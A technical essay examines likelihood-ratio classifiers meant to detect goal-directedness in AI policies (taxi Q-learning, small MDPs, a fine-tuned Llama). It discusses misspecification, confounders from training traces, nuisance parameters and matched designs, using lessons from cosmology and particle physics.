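Since there is no single correct reward distribution, evaluators can calculate the ratio under several reasonable ones and report the range. In the table above, the ratio for Always left ranges from 1.26 to 2, so it is evidence for a goal under every distribution. The ratio for Stay is at most 0.17, so it is always evidence against a goal. The ratio for Switch ranges from 0 to 1.44, so whether it is evidence for or against a goal depends on the distribution.

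Evaluators can also follow Ormondroyd and colleagues and work out what would reverse the conclusion. With uniform transition rewards, URS produces Always left 35.4% of the time, compared with 25% under UPS. The likelihood ratio would fall below 1 if the baseline process produced Always left more than 35.4% of the time, which a baseline that favours simple rules could easily do.

Bevins, Handley and Gessey-Jones (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Tension Statistics using Neural Ratio Estimators*, take a different approach to removing the effect of prior width. They test whether two experiments agree about the universe, using the ratio of the probability of both datasets under shared parameters to the product of their separate probabilities. A wider prior raises this ratio because it makes agreement more surprising.

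They trained a classifier on matched and mismatched pairs of simulated datasets, then used it to compute the ratio for thousands of new matched pairs. These ratios show the normal range for experiments that agree, given the same prior. When they widened the prior in a test problem, both the observed ratio and the normal range rose, and the observed ratio stayed at roughly the same position within that range. For two large galaxy surveys, the natural logarithm of the ratio was 2.57, which corresponds to a tension of only about 1.2 standard deviations when compared with simulated pairs that agree. The classifier became inaccurate when the logarithm was above about 10.

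Evaluators could likewise report where a policy's ratio falls among those of known goal policies. Always left has the highest ratio of any URS policy whether the rewards belong to transitions or to rooms, although its ratio changes from 1.42 to 2. But a policy's position can still depend on which goals are possible. With transition rewards, 29% of URS policies have a ratio as low as Switch's, while none do with room rewards.

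### Two wrong descriptions

The developers of a deployed AI system chose particular data and objectives, rather than drawing a reward function at random or choosing every action at random. Most of the test cases in Xu and Rivera's experiments also came from neither random process, including the ordinary taxi policies and the language model trained on people's preferences.

The ratio still has a value for such a policy, but it shows only which process describes the policy less badly. Let $q$ be the true distribution of policies from some other source. Averaged over policies from that source, the logarithm of the ratio is

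$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln\frac{p_1(\pi)}{p_0(\pi)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_1).$$

Each KL divergence measures how badly one process describes the source. If the divergence is 500 nats for the baseline process and 450 for the goal process, both describe the source very poorly, but the average log ratio is still 50, which corresponds to a ratio of about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

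For example, suppose that a system can either stay or move in each of 500 states. URS policies move in each state with a probability of 60%, and UPS policies with a probability of 50%, independently of the other states. The policy under test moves in 400 states. Its ratio is

$$1.2^{400} \times 0.8^{100} \approx 10^{22}$$

in favour of URS. But URS policies move in about 300 states, with a standard deviation of 11, so a policy with 400 moves is nine standard deviations from what URS usually produces. Someone might simply have programmed the system to keep moving.

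Something similar may have happened with the altered taxi policies, which got a stronger URS rating than the originals. A classifier that relies on how often a policy stays in place could give a strong URS rating to any policy that moves unusually often, whether or not URS would produce it.

In the 500-state example, comparing the ratio with those of known goal policies would reveal the problem. A typical URS policy there has a ratio of about 20,000, so a ratio of $10^{22}$ should raise suspicion rather than count as exceptionally strong evidence.

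### What misspecification means

Statisticians call a simulator misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the real data. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) notes that realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree. Researchers therefore need to know whether the mismatch is large enough to affect their conclusion.

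*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) distinguishes three causes, all of which have counterparts for policies:

- The simulator may be unable to represent the real mechanism. For example, a real system may make systematic mistakes, while the goal process adds only random errors.
- The prior may give little weight to the parameters that fit the data. A system may have a goal that the reward distribution almost never includes.
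- The observation may lie outside the range of the simulated data, like the policy that moves in 400 states.

Better training does not solve any of these problems. Training minimises the average loss over simulated data rather than real data, so even a fully trained network can give wrong answers when the simulator is wrong (*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, 2025).

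One response is to redefine the estimation target. Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, define it as the parameter value that brings the model as close as possible to the truth, and provide methods that remain valid when no value fits exactly. An analyst could similarly describe $G$ as a measure of which process is closer to a policy. This description is more accurate, but much weaker than the claim that the policy probably came from optimising a goal.

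### Networks tested on other simulated universes

Cosmologists have tested what happens when networks receive data from a simulator they were not trained on. The CAMELS project consists of thousands of simulations of how galaxies form. No computer can follow every star in such a simulation, so programmers approximate the effects of exploding stars and black holes. The simulations are grouped into suites, each with its own code and approximations. Researchers can train a network on one suite and test it on another, where they also know the correct answer.

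*Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2022) reports that neural networks trained on one suite of simulations could infer the density of matter in the universe from the properties of a single simulated galaxy. The networks were accurate on new galaxies from that suite but failed on galaxies from a different suite.

*Cosmology with one galaxy?* (Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same main title, extended the test to four suites. Its networks estimated the matter density, with an uncertainty, from 14 properties of a galaxy. The table shows how often the error exceeded about 3.2 times the stated uncertainty for a network trained on the IllustrisTNG suite. If the stated uncertainties were correct and the errors normally distributed, this would happen for about 0.2% of galaxies.

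| Suite used for testing | Galaxies with such errors |
|---|---|
| Astrid | 5% |
| SIMBA | 27% |
| Magneticum | 38% |

The network did reasonably well on most galaxies and failed badly on the rest. The worst failures tended to be on galaxies whose properties were rare or absent in the training data. Removing the galaxies with large errors greatly improved the results, but Echeverri and colleagues could do this only because they knew the true matter density.

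Training the network on two suites did not improve its performance on a third. The researchers suggest that the network may first identify which suite a galaxy comes from and then apply what it learned about that suite. A classifier trained on policies from two training algorithms could similarly identify which algorithm produced a policy and then apply what it learned about that algorithm.

Other networks, many of them graph neural networks like the taxi classifiers, work with whole catalogues of galaxies. In *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs* (2022), networks trained on IllustrisTNG gave estimates that were too high on SIMBA, and networks trained on SIMBA gave estimates that were too low on IllustrisTNG. SIMBA catalogues averaged about 1,200 galaxies, compared with 700 for IllustrisTNG. In *Robust Field-level Likelihood-free Inference with Galaxies* (2023), predictions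 were worst for catalogues with more galaxies than the networks had seen in training, and removing some of the smaller galaxies improved the predictions. Networks trained on Astrid, which covers a wider range of galaxy numbers, worked across the other suites.

*The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (Nagamine, Oku et al., 2026) repeated this kind of test with a new suite. A graph network trained on IllustrisTNG failed to recover the matter density and was overconfident, mainly for simulations with more galaxies than any in its training set. For simulations with galaxy counts within the training range, its error for the matter density was only 1.5 times as large as on IllustrisTNG.

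These results suggest that variety in the training data helps more than adding another source. *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification* (2026) mentions another remedy, unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled data from the new simulator to make a network less sensitive to differences between simulators. It can improve transfer between IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, but it needs many examples from the new source, and an evaluator may have only one AI system to test.

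The comparison with policies is imperfect. Deciding which of two processes better explains a policy may be easier than estimating a density precisely, so some errors that ruin a density estimate might leave a policy's likelihood ratio on the correct side of 1. But the simulation suites have much more in common than a taxi policy trained on random rewards and a deployed AI system do. The suites all represent the same physical universe, and Nagamine and colleagues note that programmers tuned several of them to match similar observations.

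### Checks before reporting a ratio

*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes several ways to detect misspecification. The simplest is to plot summaries of the simulated data and check whether the real observation falls within their range. For a policy, the summaries could include how often it stays in place, how long its loops are and how many states it can reach. An evaluator would compare these with the same summaries for fresh policies from both processes. In the 500-state example, counting moves would be enough to show that neither process normally produces the policy.

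A more thorough check is to fit a probability distribution to the simulated data and see whether the real observation is exceptionally improbable under it. UPS gives every policy the same probability, so no policy can be exceptionally improbable, and the evaluator should instead estimate the distribution of the summaries. Any individual policy with 400 moves is as likely under UPS as any with 250, but far fewer policies have 400 moves, so a summary of 400 is much less probable.

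For more complicated data, the guide suggests looking for unusual observations in a network's internal representation. The taxi classifiers compute such a representation before they produce a score, so an evaluator could measure how far a policy's representation is from those of the training policies.

The number of training policies limits all these checks. With 50 policies from each process, an evaluator can say at most that a policy is more extreme than all 50 from one process. This would happen by chance about 2% of the time for a given summary and direction, and is more likely to happen at least once when the evaluator checks many summaries.

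A policy can also pass these checks and still get a wrong ratio. In *The CAMELS project* (2023), a network used maps of matter to estimate how clumpy the matter is. It was trained on the IllustrisTNG simulations and also worked on SIMBA, but it gave biased results on Astrid, even though the Astrid maps looked more like its training data than the SIMBA maps did. A network may rely on features that people would not think to compare.

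It is therefore worth testing policy classifiers the way CAMELS tests networks. Researchers could train a classifier on policies from Q-learning and test it on policies that another algorithm optimised for known random rewards. They could also test it on random policies generated differently from those in the training set. If the ratios are no longer calibrated, there is little reason to trust the classifier on a deployed system.

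If a policy fails the checks, the evaluator should report that neither process describes it well and withhold the ratio. Even the range check is impossible for the language-model experiments without more training runs. They had only one model per class, so nobody knows how much models from the same process normally differ.

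## Confounders: differences between the processes other than goals

A confounder is a difference between the two sets of policies that is unrelated to goals but helps the classifier separate them. For example, optimised policies carry traces of the program that optimised them as well as of the goal, and a classifier learns from both. A policy can therefore look typical of the goal process and still get a misleading likelihood ratio.

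Suppose we divide the description of a policy into a part $b$, which determines how the system behaves, and a trace $t$, which the training procedure leaves behind. The likelihood ratio then has two factors:

$$\frac{p_1(b,t)}{p_0(b,t)} = \frac{p_1(b)}{p_0(b)} \times \frac{p_1(t\mid b)}{p_0(t\mid b)}.$$

The first factor is evidence from behaviour and the second is evidence from the trace. A classifier estimates their product. A perfect classifier gets this product exactly right and so correctly compares the two procedures as the researchers ran them, but nearly all of the product may come from the trace.

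Calibration tests can't reveal whether a classifier is relying on traces of the two procedures that are unrelated to goals, because fresh policies from the same procedures carry the same traces. More training data doesn't help either, since it lets the classifier pick up fainter traces.

### Actions in states where the taxi never acts

The taxi environment shows how large the second factor can get. According to Gymnasium's *Taxi* documentation, only 404 of the game's 500 states can occur. In 100 of the 500, the passenger is already at the destination. Delivering the passenger ends the episode, so 96 of these states never occur, and the other four occur only when an episode ends. The taxi therefore never acts in any of the 100.

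Q-learning changes an entry in its table only after the system has taken that action in that state, so the entries for these 100 states keep their starting values. Suppose the tables start at zero and ties go to the lowest-numbered action, which is driving south. Every trained policy then goes south in all 100 states. UPS does so with a probability of $1/6^{100}$, so these states alone multiply the ratio of URS to UPS by $6^{100}$, or about $6 \times 10^{77}$. (Counting only the 96 states that never occur gives $6^{96}$, about $5 \times 10^{74}$.)

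These actions never affect a journey. But if someone wrote a flawless taxi policy by hand and filled in the 100 states at random, its correct ratio would almost certainly be 0, because the training procedure never produces such a policy. An untrained table goes south in every state, including these 100, so it carries the full trace.

A classifier could exploit this without identifying the unreachable states, by counting the states where a policy goes south, which even a small graph network can do. A random policy goes south in about 83 of the 500 states, with a standard deviation of 8. A policy that goes south in the 100 unreachable states and in a sixth of the others does so in about 167, which is ten standard deviations more.

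Xu and Rivera give the learning rate, discount factor and exploration schedule for their tables, but not the starting values or the rule for ties, so the calculation shows only what could have happened. If it did happen, it would help explain one odd result, the strong URS rating for ordinary Taxi policies after only ten episodes of training. Nearly all rewards in the ordinary game are negative, so in a table that starts at zero, untried actions usually have higher values than tried ones. After ten episodes, much of the policy would still reflect the starting table and the numbering of the actions.

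An evaluator can easily test this by randomising the actions in the 100 states of a test policy and rating it again. The taxi's behaviour stays the same, so the rating should too. If the rating changes, researchers can leave these states out of the classifier's input or randomise them in both classes before training. Giving every policy its own random numbering of the actions would not be enough, because a trained policy would still take a single action in all 100 states, and the factor would fall only from $6^{100}$ to $6^{99}$.

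The comparison of USS with URS doesn't have this problem. Q-learning produces both classes, so both have the same actions in the 100 states and the second factor is 1.

### Ties in the MDP solver

For the small MDPs, Xu and Rivera computed optimal policies with a Python library, pymdptoolbox's *Markov Decision Process (MDP) Toolbox*. It picks the best action with argmax, which returns the first action when several tie for the maximum. Exact ties almost never occur under URS, because every transition has its own random reward, but they are common under USS when few transitions have rewards, since several unrewarded actions may lead to equally good states.

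The effect is easy to calculate for two rooms when USS rewards only one transition. The table shows the ratio of USS to UPS under three rules for ties.

| Policy | Coin toss | Always go left | Always go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Switch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two rooms are interchangeable, so Always left and Always right should have the same likelihood ratio. But if left is the lower-numbered action, argmax breaks ties in its favor, which makes one ratio three times the other.

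There are good reasons to think that this did not drive the results for the small MDPs. The classifiers did about equally well when URS, which has almost no ties, replaced USS as the goal process. They also failed to separate USS from URS, although a strong trace of the tie rule would have let them do so. And the most predictive features, such as self-loops, don't include the numbers of the actions. (The tie rule could still affect self-loops if the self-loop had the same number in every state.)

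For the taxi, Xu and Rivera gave tiny random rewards instead of zeros to the 99% of states that were not supposed to matter under USS, so that fewer policies would perform about equally well. The paper prints the range as $10^{-9}$ to $10^{9}$. The upper limit is probably a misprint, because rewards that large would be far larger than the five that were supposed to matter, and the USS tables had much smaller entries than the URS tables.

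The tiny rewards can make a USS policy much like a URS policy. This happens when none of the five important rewards is both positive and reachable, because the best policy then avoids the penalties and otherwise optimises the tiny rewards. If the five states with important rewards are drawn at random from all 500, each has about a 40% chance of being reachable and having a positive reward. In about 7.5% of draws, none of the five is reachable with a positive reward, so about four of the 50 USS policies would probably look like URS policies.

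### The code for the sparse loss

The language-model experiment has a possible confounder in its loss function. The sparse loss should compare the model's predictions at one or ten random positions in a text with the correct tokens at the same positions. The code Xu and Rivera print calls a function once to select the predictions and again to select the correct tokens. If each call draws its own positions, the positions will rarely match. In a text of 200 tokens, a single pair would match one time in 200. Training would then mostly teach the model to predict tokens from unrelated places in the text, and the classifier could recognise a model trained this way by the resulting damage.

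It is unclear whether this happened, because the paper does not include the function that selects the positions. The function's name refers to random tokens, but a comment in the code and the accompanying text refer to the last tokens. If the function selected the last tokens, the positions would match, but the sparse models would have trained mainly on the ends of the solutions, where the final answers are. The printed code also can't be exactly what the researchers ran, because for ten tokens it passes −10 as an array size, which causes an error in PyTorch, the library they used.

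The printed code for the dense loss compares the output at each position with the token at the same position, but Llama's output at each position predicts the next token. Unless the researchers had already shifted the correct tokens by one, the dense loss trained the model to repeat the token it had just read.

Any of these differences could let a classifier separate the models and generalise to a second collection of maths problems, even if sparsity contributed nothing. Rerunning the experiment with shifted tokens and a single draw of positions for both selections would show whether sparsity contributes.

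### The controls in the taxi experiment

Xu and Rivera tried to keep confounders out of the taxi data. As a first control, they gave the classifiers only the policies, not the Q-tables. The entries in USS tables were much smaller than those in URS tables, so a classifier could have told the two apart by size alone. Size is unrelated to the goal a system pursues, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the long-run rewards by ten and leaves the best actions unchanged. If the tables start at zero, this also holds at every step of Q-learning, so withholding the tables removes the difference completely.

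Xu and Rivera's second control addressed the concern that a classifier might detect how much training a policy had received instead of how goal-directed it was. They added policies from Monte Carlo tree search to half of the USS and URS datasets. This makes it harder for the classifier to rely on traits typical of Q-learning policies, but it only weakens the signal from a trait that is more common in one class than in the other. Suppose that among Q-learning policies, 90% in USS and 30% in URS show some sign of unfinished training, for a ratio of 3. If tree search supplies half of each class and 10% of its policies show the same sign, the shares become 50% and 20%, and the ratio falls only to 2.5.

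Both classes also had the same number of training episodes, but this does not make them equally well trained. A learner takes longer to find five important rewards among 500 states than to find a reward in every state. Controlling for how well each policy performs on its own reward function, as suggested in a note to the April 2024 version of the experiment, would address this directly.

When Xu and Rivera replaced every action with its opposite, the ratings did not change, and they suspected that the classifiers were tracking how often a policy stays in place. This is plausible because driving into a wall has no effect in the game, and neither does trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place. Based on the map in the documentation, about 54% of state-action pairs leave the taxi where it is, so a random policy stays put in about 268 of the 500 states. A policy that optimises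 rewards on states has a reason to stay only in unusually good ones. Counting the states in which a policy stays put could therefore separate URS from UPS almost perfectly, without any information about where the taxi is going.

The swap does not preserve every case in which the taxi stays put. A taxi that drives into a wall usually moves after the swap, while one that wrongly attempts a pickup still stays where it is, because a drop-off usually fails there too. A cleaner test would change the routes but keep exactly the same states in which the taxi stays put.

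Whether staying put is a confounder depends on what it reflects. Avoiding useless actions is part of pursuing a goal efficiently, so it is some evidence of optimisation, but its strength as evidence depends on how many useless actions the game's designers included.

### How easily classifiers recognise a training procedure

Research suggests that training procedures often leave traces in neural networks that a classifier can find. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 networks with different datasets, optimisation procedures and architectures, and saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights. They then trained neural classifiers to infer properties of the training setup from these weights. The classifiers could infer a great deal from a small, randomly chosen set of consecutive weights.

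*MLDS* (2021) reports a similar experiment with 1,000 networks for each source of training data. Its classifiers predicted the source from a network's weights. The best classifier, a neural network, was nearly perfect with five sources and far better than chance with 100.

Classifiers can also identify a language model from its text alone. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that do this after training on 10,000 texts from each model. *Beyond Via* (2026) tests whether a classifier can tell which language model polished the abstract of an academic paper, which is harder because much of the content comes from the human author.

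| Study | What the classifier identifies | Options | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MLDS* | source of training data | 5 | 99–100% | 20% |
| *MLDS* | source of training data | 100 | 46% | 1% |
| *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* | author of a text | 5 | 97.1% | 20% |
| *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* | Qwen2.5-7B before or after instruction training | 2 | 96.8% | 50% |
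| *Beyond Via* | model that polished an abstract | 2 | 80–90% | 50% |
| *Beyond Via* | model that polished an abstract | 4 | about 60% | 25% |

(The figures from *Beyond Via* are the best results over several settings, so they are somewhat flattering.)

The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, share the same original training, and the classifier had to distinguish them using only their text. A calibrated classifier that always assigned its answer a probability of 0.968 would produce a likelihood ratio of 30. If a researcher used instruction-trained models as the goal class and the original models as the baseline, this kind of trace could produce a ratio of 30 whether or not the training had created any goals.

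Activations give a classifier more information than text does. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on a narrow subject is easy to detect in activations. The Llama classifiers received activations from models fine-tuned on maths problems, so their accuracy of above 70% is weak evidence that they detected sparsity in particular.

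Similar procedures are harder to tell apart. When all the candidates came from the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy fell to 59.8%. This suggests that researchers can weaken the traces by making the two processes more alike.

### Nuisance parameters

Particle physicists have a standard way to handle differences they know about. A nuisance parameter $\nu$ is an unknown quantity that affects the data but that they don't want to measure. For example, a small error in a detector's energy scale shifts every measured energy and could make ordinary collisions look like a signal. Physicists simulate collisions with many values of $\nu$ and give $\nu$ to the classifier as an additional input, so the classifier learns how the data depend on $\nu$ under each hypothesis.

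Since the true value of $\nu$ is unknown, it has to drop out of the final result. Averaging weights each value by its prior probability, while profiling uses the best-fitting value under each hypothesis:

$$\frac{\int p_1(x\mid\nu)\,p(\nu)\,d\nu}{\int p_0(x\mid\nu)\,p(\nu)\,d\nu} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\max_\nu p_1(x\mid\nu)}{\max_\nu p_0(x\mid\nu)}.$$

The rule for ties can serve as a nuisance parameter in the two-room world. If ties are equally likely to go left or right, averaging gives Always left a ratio of $(1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1$, the same ratio it gets if every tie is decided by a coin toss. Profiling uses whichever rule fits best, so Always left and Always right both get 1.5.

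The profiled ratios of the four policies average 1.25 under UPS, whereas a true likelihood ratio would average 1. Profiling favours the goal process here because it lets us choose the tie rule after seeing the policy, while UPS has no tie rule. Physicists can correct for this by simulating how the profiled ratio varies under each hypothesis, as the ATLAS Collaboration did for the final statistic of its off-shell Higgs measurement.

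For policies, the nuisance parameters would include the learning rate, the starting values of the table, the number of episodes and the rule for breaking ties. Averaging over these settings is simpler than profiling, because researchers only need to draw them at random for each policy in the training set, using the same distribution for both classes. If an evaluator knows how the system under test was trained, the classifier can instead take the settings as an input.

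This works for comparing USS with URS, but not for comparing URS with UPS, because a policy chosen at random has no learning rate or number of episodes. No matter how the settings vary in the goal class, every URS policy comes from a training run, unlike the UPS policies.

### Classifiers that ignore a nuisance parameter

Physicists can also train a classifier to be insensitive to a nuisance parameter, which they call decorrelation. In adversarial training, a second network tries to infer the nuisance parameter from the classifier's score. The classifier's training minimises

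$$L_{\text{class}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is its own loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of the second network, and $\lambda$ sets how much insensitivity matters. The classifier therefore does best when it separates the classes well and the second network fails.

For policies, the second network could be trained to predict the number of training episodes. It should do this separately within each class. Otherwise, if one class tends to have more episodes, the classifier could be penalised for separating the classes by their goals.

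Making a classifier insensitive to a nuisance parameter usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, because it has to ignore useful information that can't be separated from that parameter. The score also no longer estimates $s^*$, so researchers have to estimate the likelihood ratio from histograms of scores instead of from $s/(1-s)$.

A more serious danger is that decorrelation can hide uncertainty without reducing it. Aishik Ghosh and Benjamin Nachman warned physicists about this in 2021. For some parts of a collision, such as how quarks turn into sprays of other particles, physicists have only several approximate models. They often estimate their uncertainty from the difference between the results under two models. Training a classifier to give the same results for both models shrinks this difference, but both models may still be wrong in ways that affect the classifier. Ghosh and Nachman give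 examples in which the apparent uncertainty becomes much smaller than the actual uncertainty.

The equivalent for policies would be a classifier that gives the same ratings to policies from Q-learning and tree search. That agreement would not show that the ratings hold for a third method, such as language model training. Cosmologists similarly found that networks trained on two suites of simulations did no better on a third. An evaluator should therefore keep at least one training method out of the decorrelation and use it only for testing.

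### Matched designs

Avoiding confounders when generating the policies is better than correcting for them afterwards. In a matched design, both classes of policy have the same optimiser, training budget and level of performance, and differ only in the structure of their goals.

Xu and Rivera's comparison of USS with URS for the taxi already matches the optimiser and the number of episodes. To match performance as well, researchers could solve the MDP exactly for each reward function and score each trained policy from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (optimal). They would then pair each USS policy with a URS policy that has nearly the same score and discard any policy without a match. With 50 policies per class, few pairs might remain, but training more takes little compute.

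Training each policy until it reaches a fixed score would also match performance, but the training budgets would no longer match, since policies with sparse rewards would need more episodes. Another option is to solve for the optimal policies exactly and then replace the same share of actions in each with random ones. The resulting policies would have no traces of training, but they would be less like the real systems someone might want to test.

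Matching is harder when the baseline has no goal. One could replace UPS with Q-learning that receives a new random reward at every step, regardless of what the taxi does. The optimiser, the budget and the untouched entries are then the same as in the goal class, so the factor of $6^{100}$ becomes 1. But the two classes can't be matched on performance, because the baseline has no stable reward to measure it against.

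Researchers could instead pair every trained policy with a scrambled copy that stays put in the same states and takes a random state-changing action in all others. Gymnasium lists the state-changing actions for every state, so these copies are easy to make. A classifier can then no longer separate the two classes by counting how often a policy stays put, so it has to use the routes the policies take.

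This design can also remove differences that come from the goals. In the two-room world there is only one way to move from each room, so every twin is identical to its original. All policies that URS can produce get a ratio of 1, and the evidence against Stay disappears because neither class contains it. Staying in a room followed from the goals there, so it was not a confounder. Matching would do less harm in the example with six connected rooms. Some twins would divide the rooms into two separate cycles, which URS policies never do there, so policies of this kind would still have a ratio of 0. Before matching on a feature, researchers therefore need to decide whether it is a side effect of training or a consequence of having a goal.

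The language-model experiment first needs many fine-tuned models per class, all trained with the same data, number of steps and learning rate. The two losses should also use the same number of tokens per update. For example, one random token from each of 200 texts gives as many tokens as one full text of 200 tokens. A classifier should then be much less able to tell the models apart, because the two losses agree on average. If it still separated them easily, the cause would probably be an error in the code or some remaining difference in noise.

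Two further tests would show how much the traces matter. In the first, researchers train a classifier to separate two sets of URS policies that differ only in a setting such as the number of episodes. If a calibrated classifier assigns 90% probability to its answers, that setting alone can change a ratio by a factor of about nine. In the second, they train a classifier on USS policies from Q-learning and URS policies from tree search, then test it on USS policies from tree search and URS policies from Q-learning. Its accuracy will be above chance if it recognises the type of goal and below chance if it recognises the algorithm.

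### Capability as a confounder

Performance is the hardest thing to match because it is related to both goals and ability. URS policies come from a competent optimiser and UPS policies do not, so a classifier may learn to measure competence. Xu and Rivera say they don't want their classifiers merely to measure how well a policy performs. That would assume that policies trained in a certain way are goal-directed, which is the hypothesis they want to test.

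The two-room world shows how much the assumed level of ability matters. Suppose a system has a goal from URS, but in each room there is a 50% chance that a coin toss replaces its chosen action.

| Policy | Ratio for a perfect optimiser | Ratio for a clumsy optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Always left, Always right | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Switch | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.60 |

Stay rules out a goal if a system with a goal would optimise perfectly, but it is only weak evidence against one if the system would optimise clumsily. In the clumsy case, Switch has the highest likelihood ratio. A classifier trained only on competent policies would apply the ratios for perfect optimisers to every system, including clumsy ones.

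Arghal and colleagues also treat capability as a confounder, so they showed their language model the whole grid. Language-model agents, including frontier models, did poorly when part of the grid was hidden, which made it hard to tell whether they lacked the ability or lacked a goal.

They also compared grids of equal difficulty by reflecting, rotating or transposing each grid, or by swapping the starting square with the goal. These changes preserve the grid's size, the density of its walls and the length of the shortest route. None had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance, so the model did not seem to depend on a particular layout.

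In another test, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one contained a useless key. A matching grid had the same layout but no key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and often took different routes in the two grids. Since the grids were equally difficult, inability to find the goal does not explain the change in route well. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

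A policy classifier could use the same approach. Researchers would include goal policies at several levels of ability and give the classifier the level as an input. They would have to measure the tested system's ability on separate tasks, because estimating it from the same policy would count the same behaviour twice. But a baseline policy without a goal has no obvious level of ability. One solution is to take a competent policy and change the reward function at random every few steps, so that each action is a skilled response to some goal but no goal lasts. A classifier that could separate such policies from ordinary URS policies would be detecting persistence in pursuing a goal, which competence alone does not produce.

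## Whether a valid ratio measures goal-directedness

Even an exact ratio without confounders only compares two ways of generating policies. Concluding from a high ratio that a system probably has a goal takes four more premises:

- Systems with goals behave like optimisers of reward functions from some family.
- The goal process draws reward functions from that family in realistic proportions.
- The baseline process behaves like systems without goals.
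- A system that behaves as if it had a goal really has one.

These premises are harder to defend for some systems, including a lookup table copied from an optimiser, a capable system that is indifferent to its task, a system with a goal but little skill, and a complicated mechanism that has no goal and resembles neither process.

### Do systems with goals optimise rewards?

Xu and Rivera draw on coherence theorems from decision theory, which show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. These theorems do not show that real systems satisfy the axioms. Xu and Rivera note that an agent's preferences can be incomplete, so that it neither prefers one of two options nor values them equally, and that researchers disagree about whether highly capable AI systems will approximate utility maximisers.

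Some goals don't fit the format. In the two-room world, a system that wants to visit both rooms and then stay put has to remember where it has been, which a policy that depends only on the current room can't do. Adding the system's memory to the state would solve the problem, but researchers would first have to guess what it remembers.

A system with a goal but almost no skill behaves nearly at random. If the goal process includes clumsy policies, such a system gets a ratio near 1. If it doesn't, the ratio can be far too low, as when Stay got 0 instead of 0.60. No measure based only on behaviour can do much better than a ratio near 1 here, because clumsy behaviour contains little evidence of a goal.

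A goal-directed system can also have a low ratio when the family includes its goal. Under URS, the single room in the forked corridor sometimes has the highest reward, but a system built solely to reach that room had a ratio of 1/2 because most reward functions favour the other branch.

The system that is indifferent to its task is less of a problem for the ratio, because $G$ doesn't refer to a task. It can get a high ratio if it pursues something else, and will usually get a low one if it acts at random. Both results are reasonable, but a low ratio doesn't show that the system would lack goals under other instructions.

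### What systems without goals do

Few systems without goals behave as if they were tossing coins. For example, a pendulum that swings between the two rooms has no goal, but it follows Switch, which has a ratio of 14/12 in favour of a goal.

A baseline with more realistic systems could still give high ratios to goalless systems it omits. Suppose that half of all goalless systems in the two-room world toss coins, and the other half always press the same button, left or right with equal probability. The baseline then produces Always right with probability 3/8, and the ratio for this policy falls from 1.42 to 0.94. But the ratio for Switch, the pendulum's policy, doubles from 1.17 to 2.33. Adding pendulums to the baseline would correct this, but another omitted mechanism would cause the same problem. The program that keeps moving in 400 of 500 states, for example, had a ratio of about $10^{22}$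 because it resembled neither process.

An evaluator could try many baselines and report the lowest ratio. They would need to limit how complicated a baseline may be, because a baseline that always produces the policy under test gives it probability 1, and no goal process can give it a higher one.

### A lookup table copied from an optimiser

Suppose an optimiser in the two-room world has the goal of being in Right, so it presses the right-hand button in both rooms. If someone copies its actions into a lookup table, the table has the same policy as the optimiser and therefore the same ratio, 17/12.

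Suppose someone now swaps the buttons. The optimiser detects the swap, presses the left-hand button and still goes to Right. The table keeps pressing the right-hand button, so it now always ends up in Left. Its policy has become Always left, which also has a ratio of 17/12. Calculating $G$ in each world separately therefore never distinguishes the optimiser from the table.

Calculating one ratio for both worlds distinguishes the optimiser from the table. For this ratio, the goal process (URS) draws a single reward function and optimises it in both worlds. The optimiser goes Right in both, which has probability 17/48 under URS and 1/16 under UPS, so its ratio rises to 17/3, or about 5.7. The table goes Right in one world and Left in the other, which never happens under URS, so its ratio is 0.

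A larger table with entries for both worlds would match the optimiser again, but such tables soon become impractical. A table for the taxi has 500 entries, and one that also covered every combination of ten possible changes to the game would need 512,000.

*Goals and short descriptions* (2020) points to another possible difference, the length of a policy's shortest description. A typical lookup table has no description shorter than itself, while a policy from reinforcement learning can be described briefly by its training algorithm and the procedure that assigns rewards. But a table copied from an optimiser has the same short description as the original policy, and a policy such as "always press the right-hand button" has an even shorter one without needing a goal.

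### Dennett's intentional stance

The main defence of $G$ is Dennett's intentional stance, the view that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears might act as the climate changes.

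Xu and Rivera adopt this view and define goal-directed systems as those that are "well-described" as having a goal. Under this definition, resembling a system with a goal is the same as having a goal. The copied table has a goal as long as describing it as having one predicts its behavior, and it loses that goal when someone swaps the buttons.

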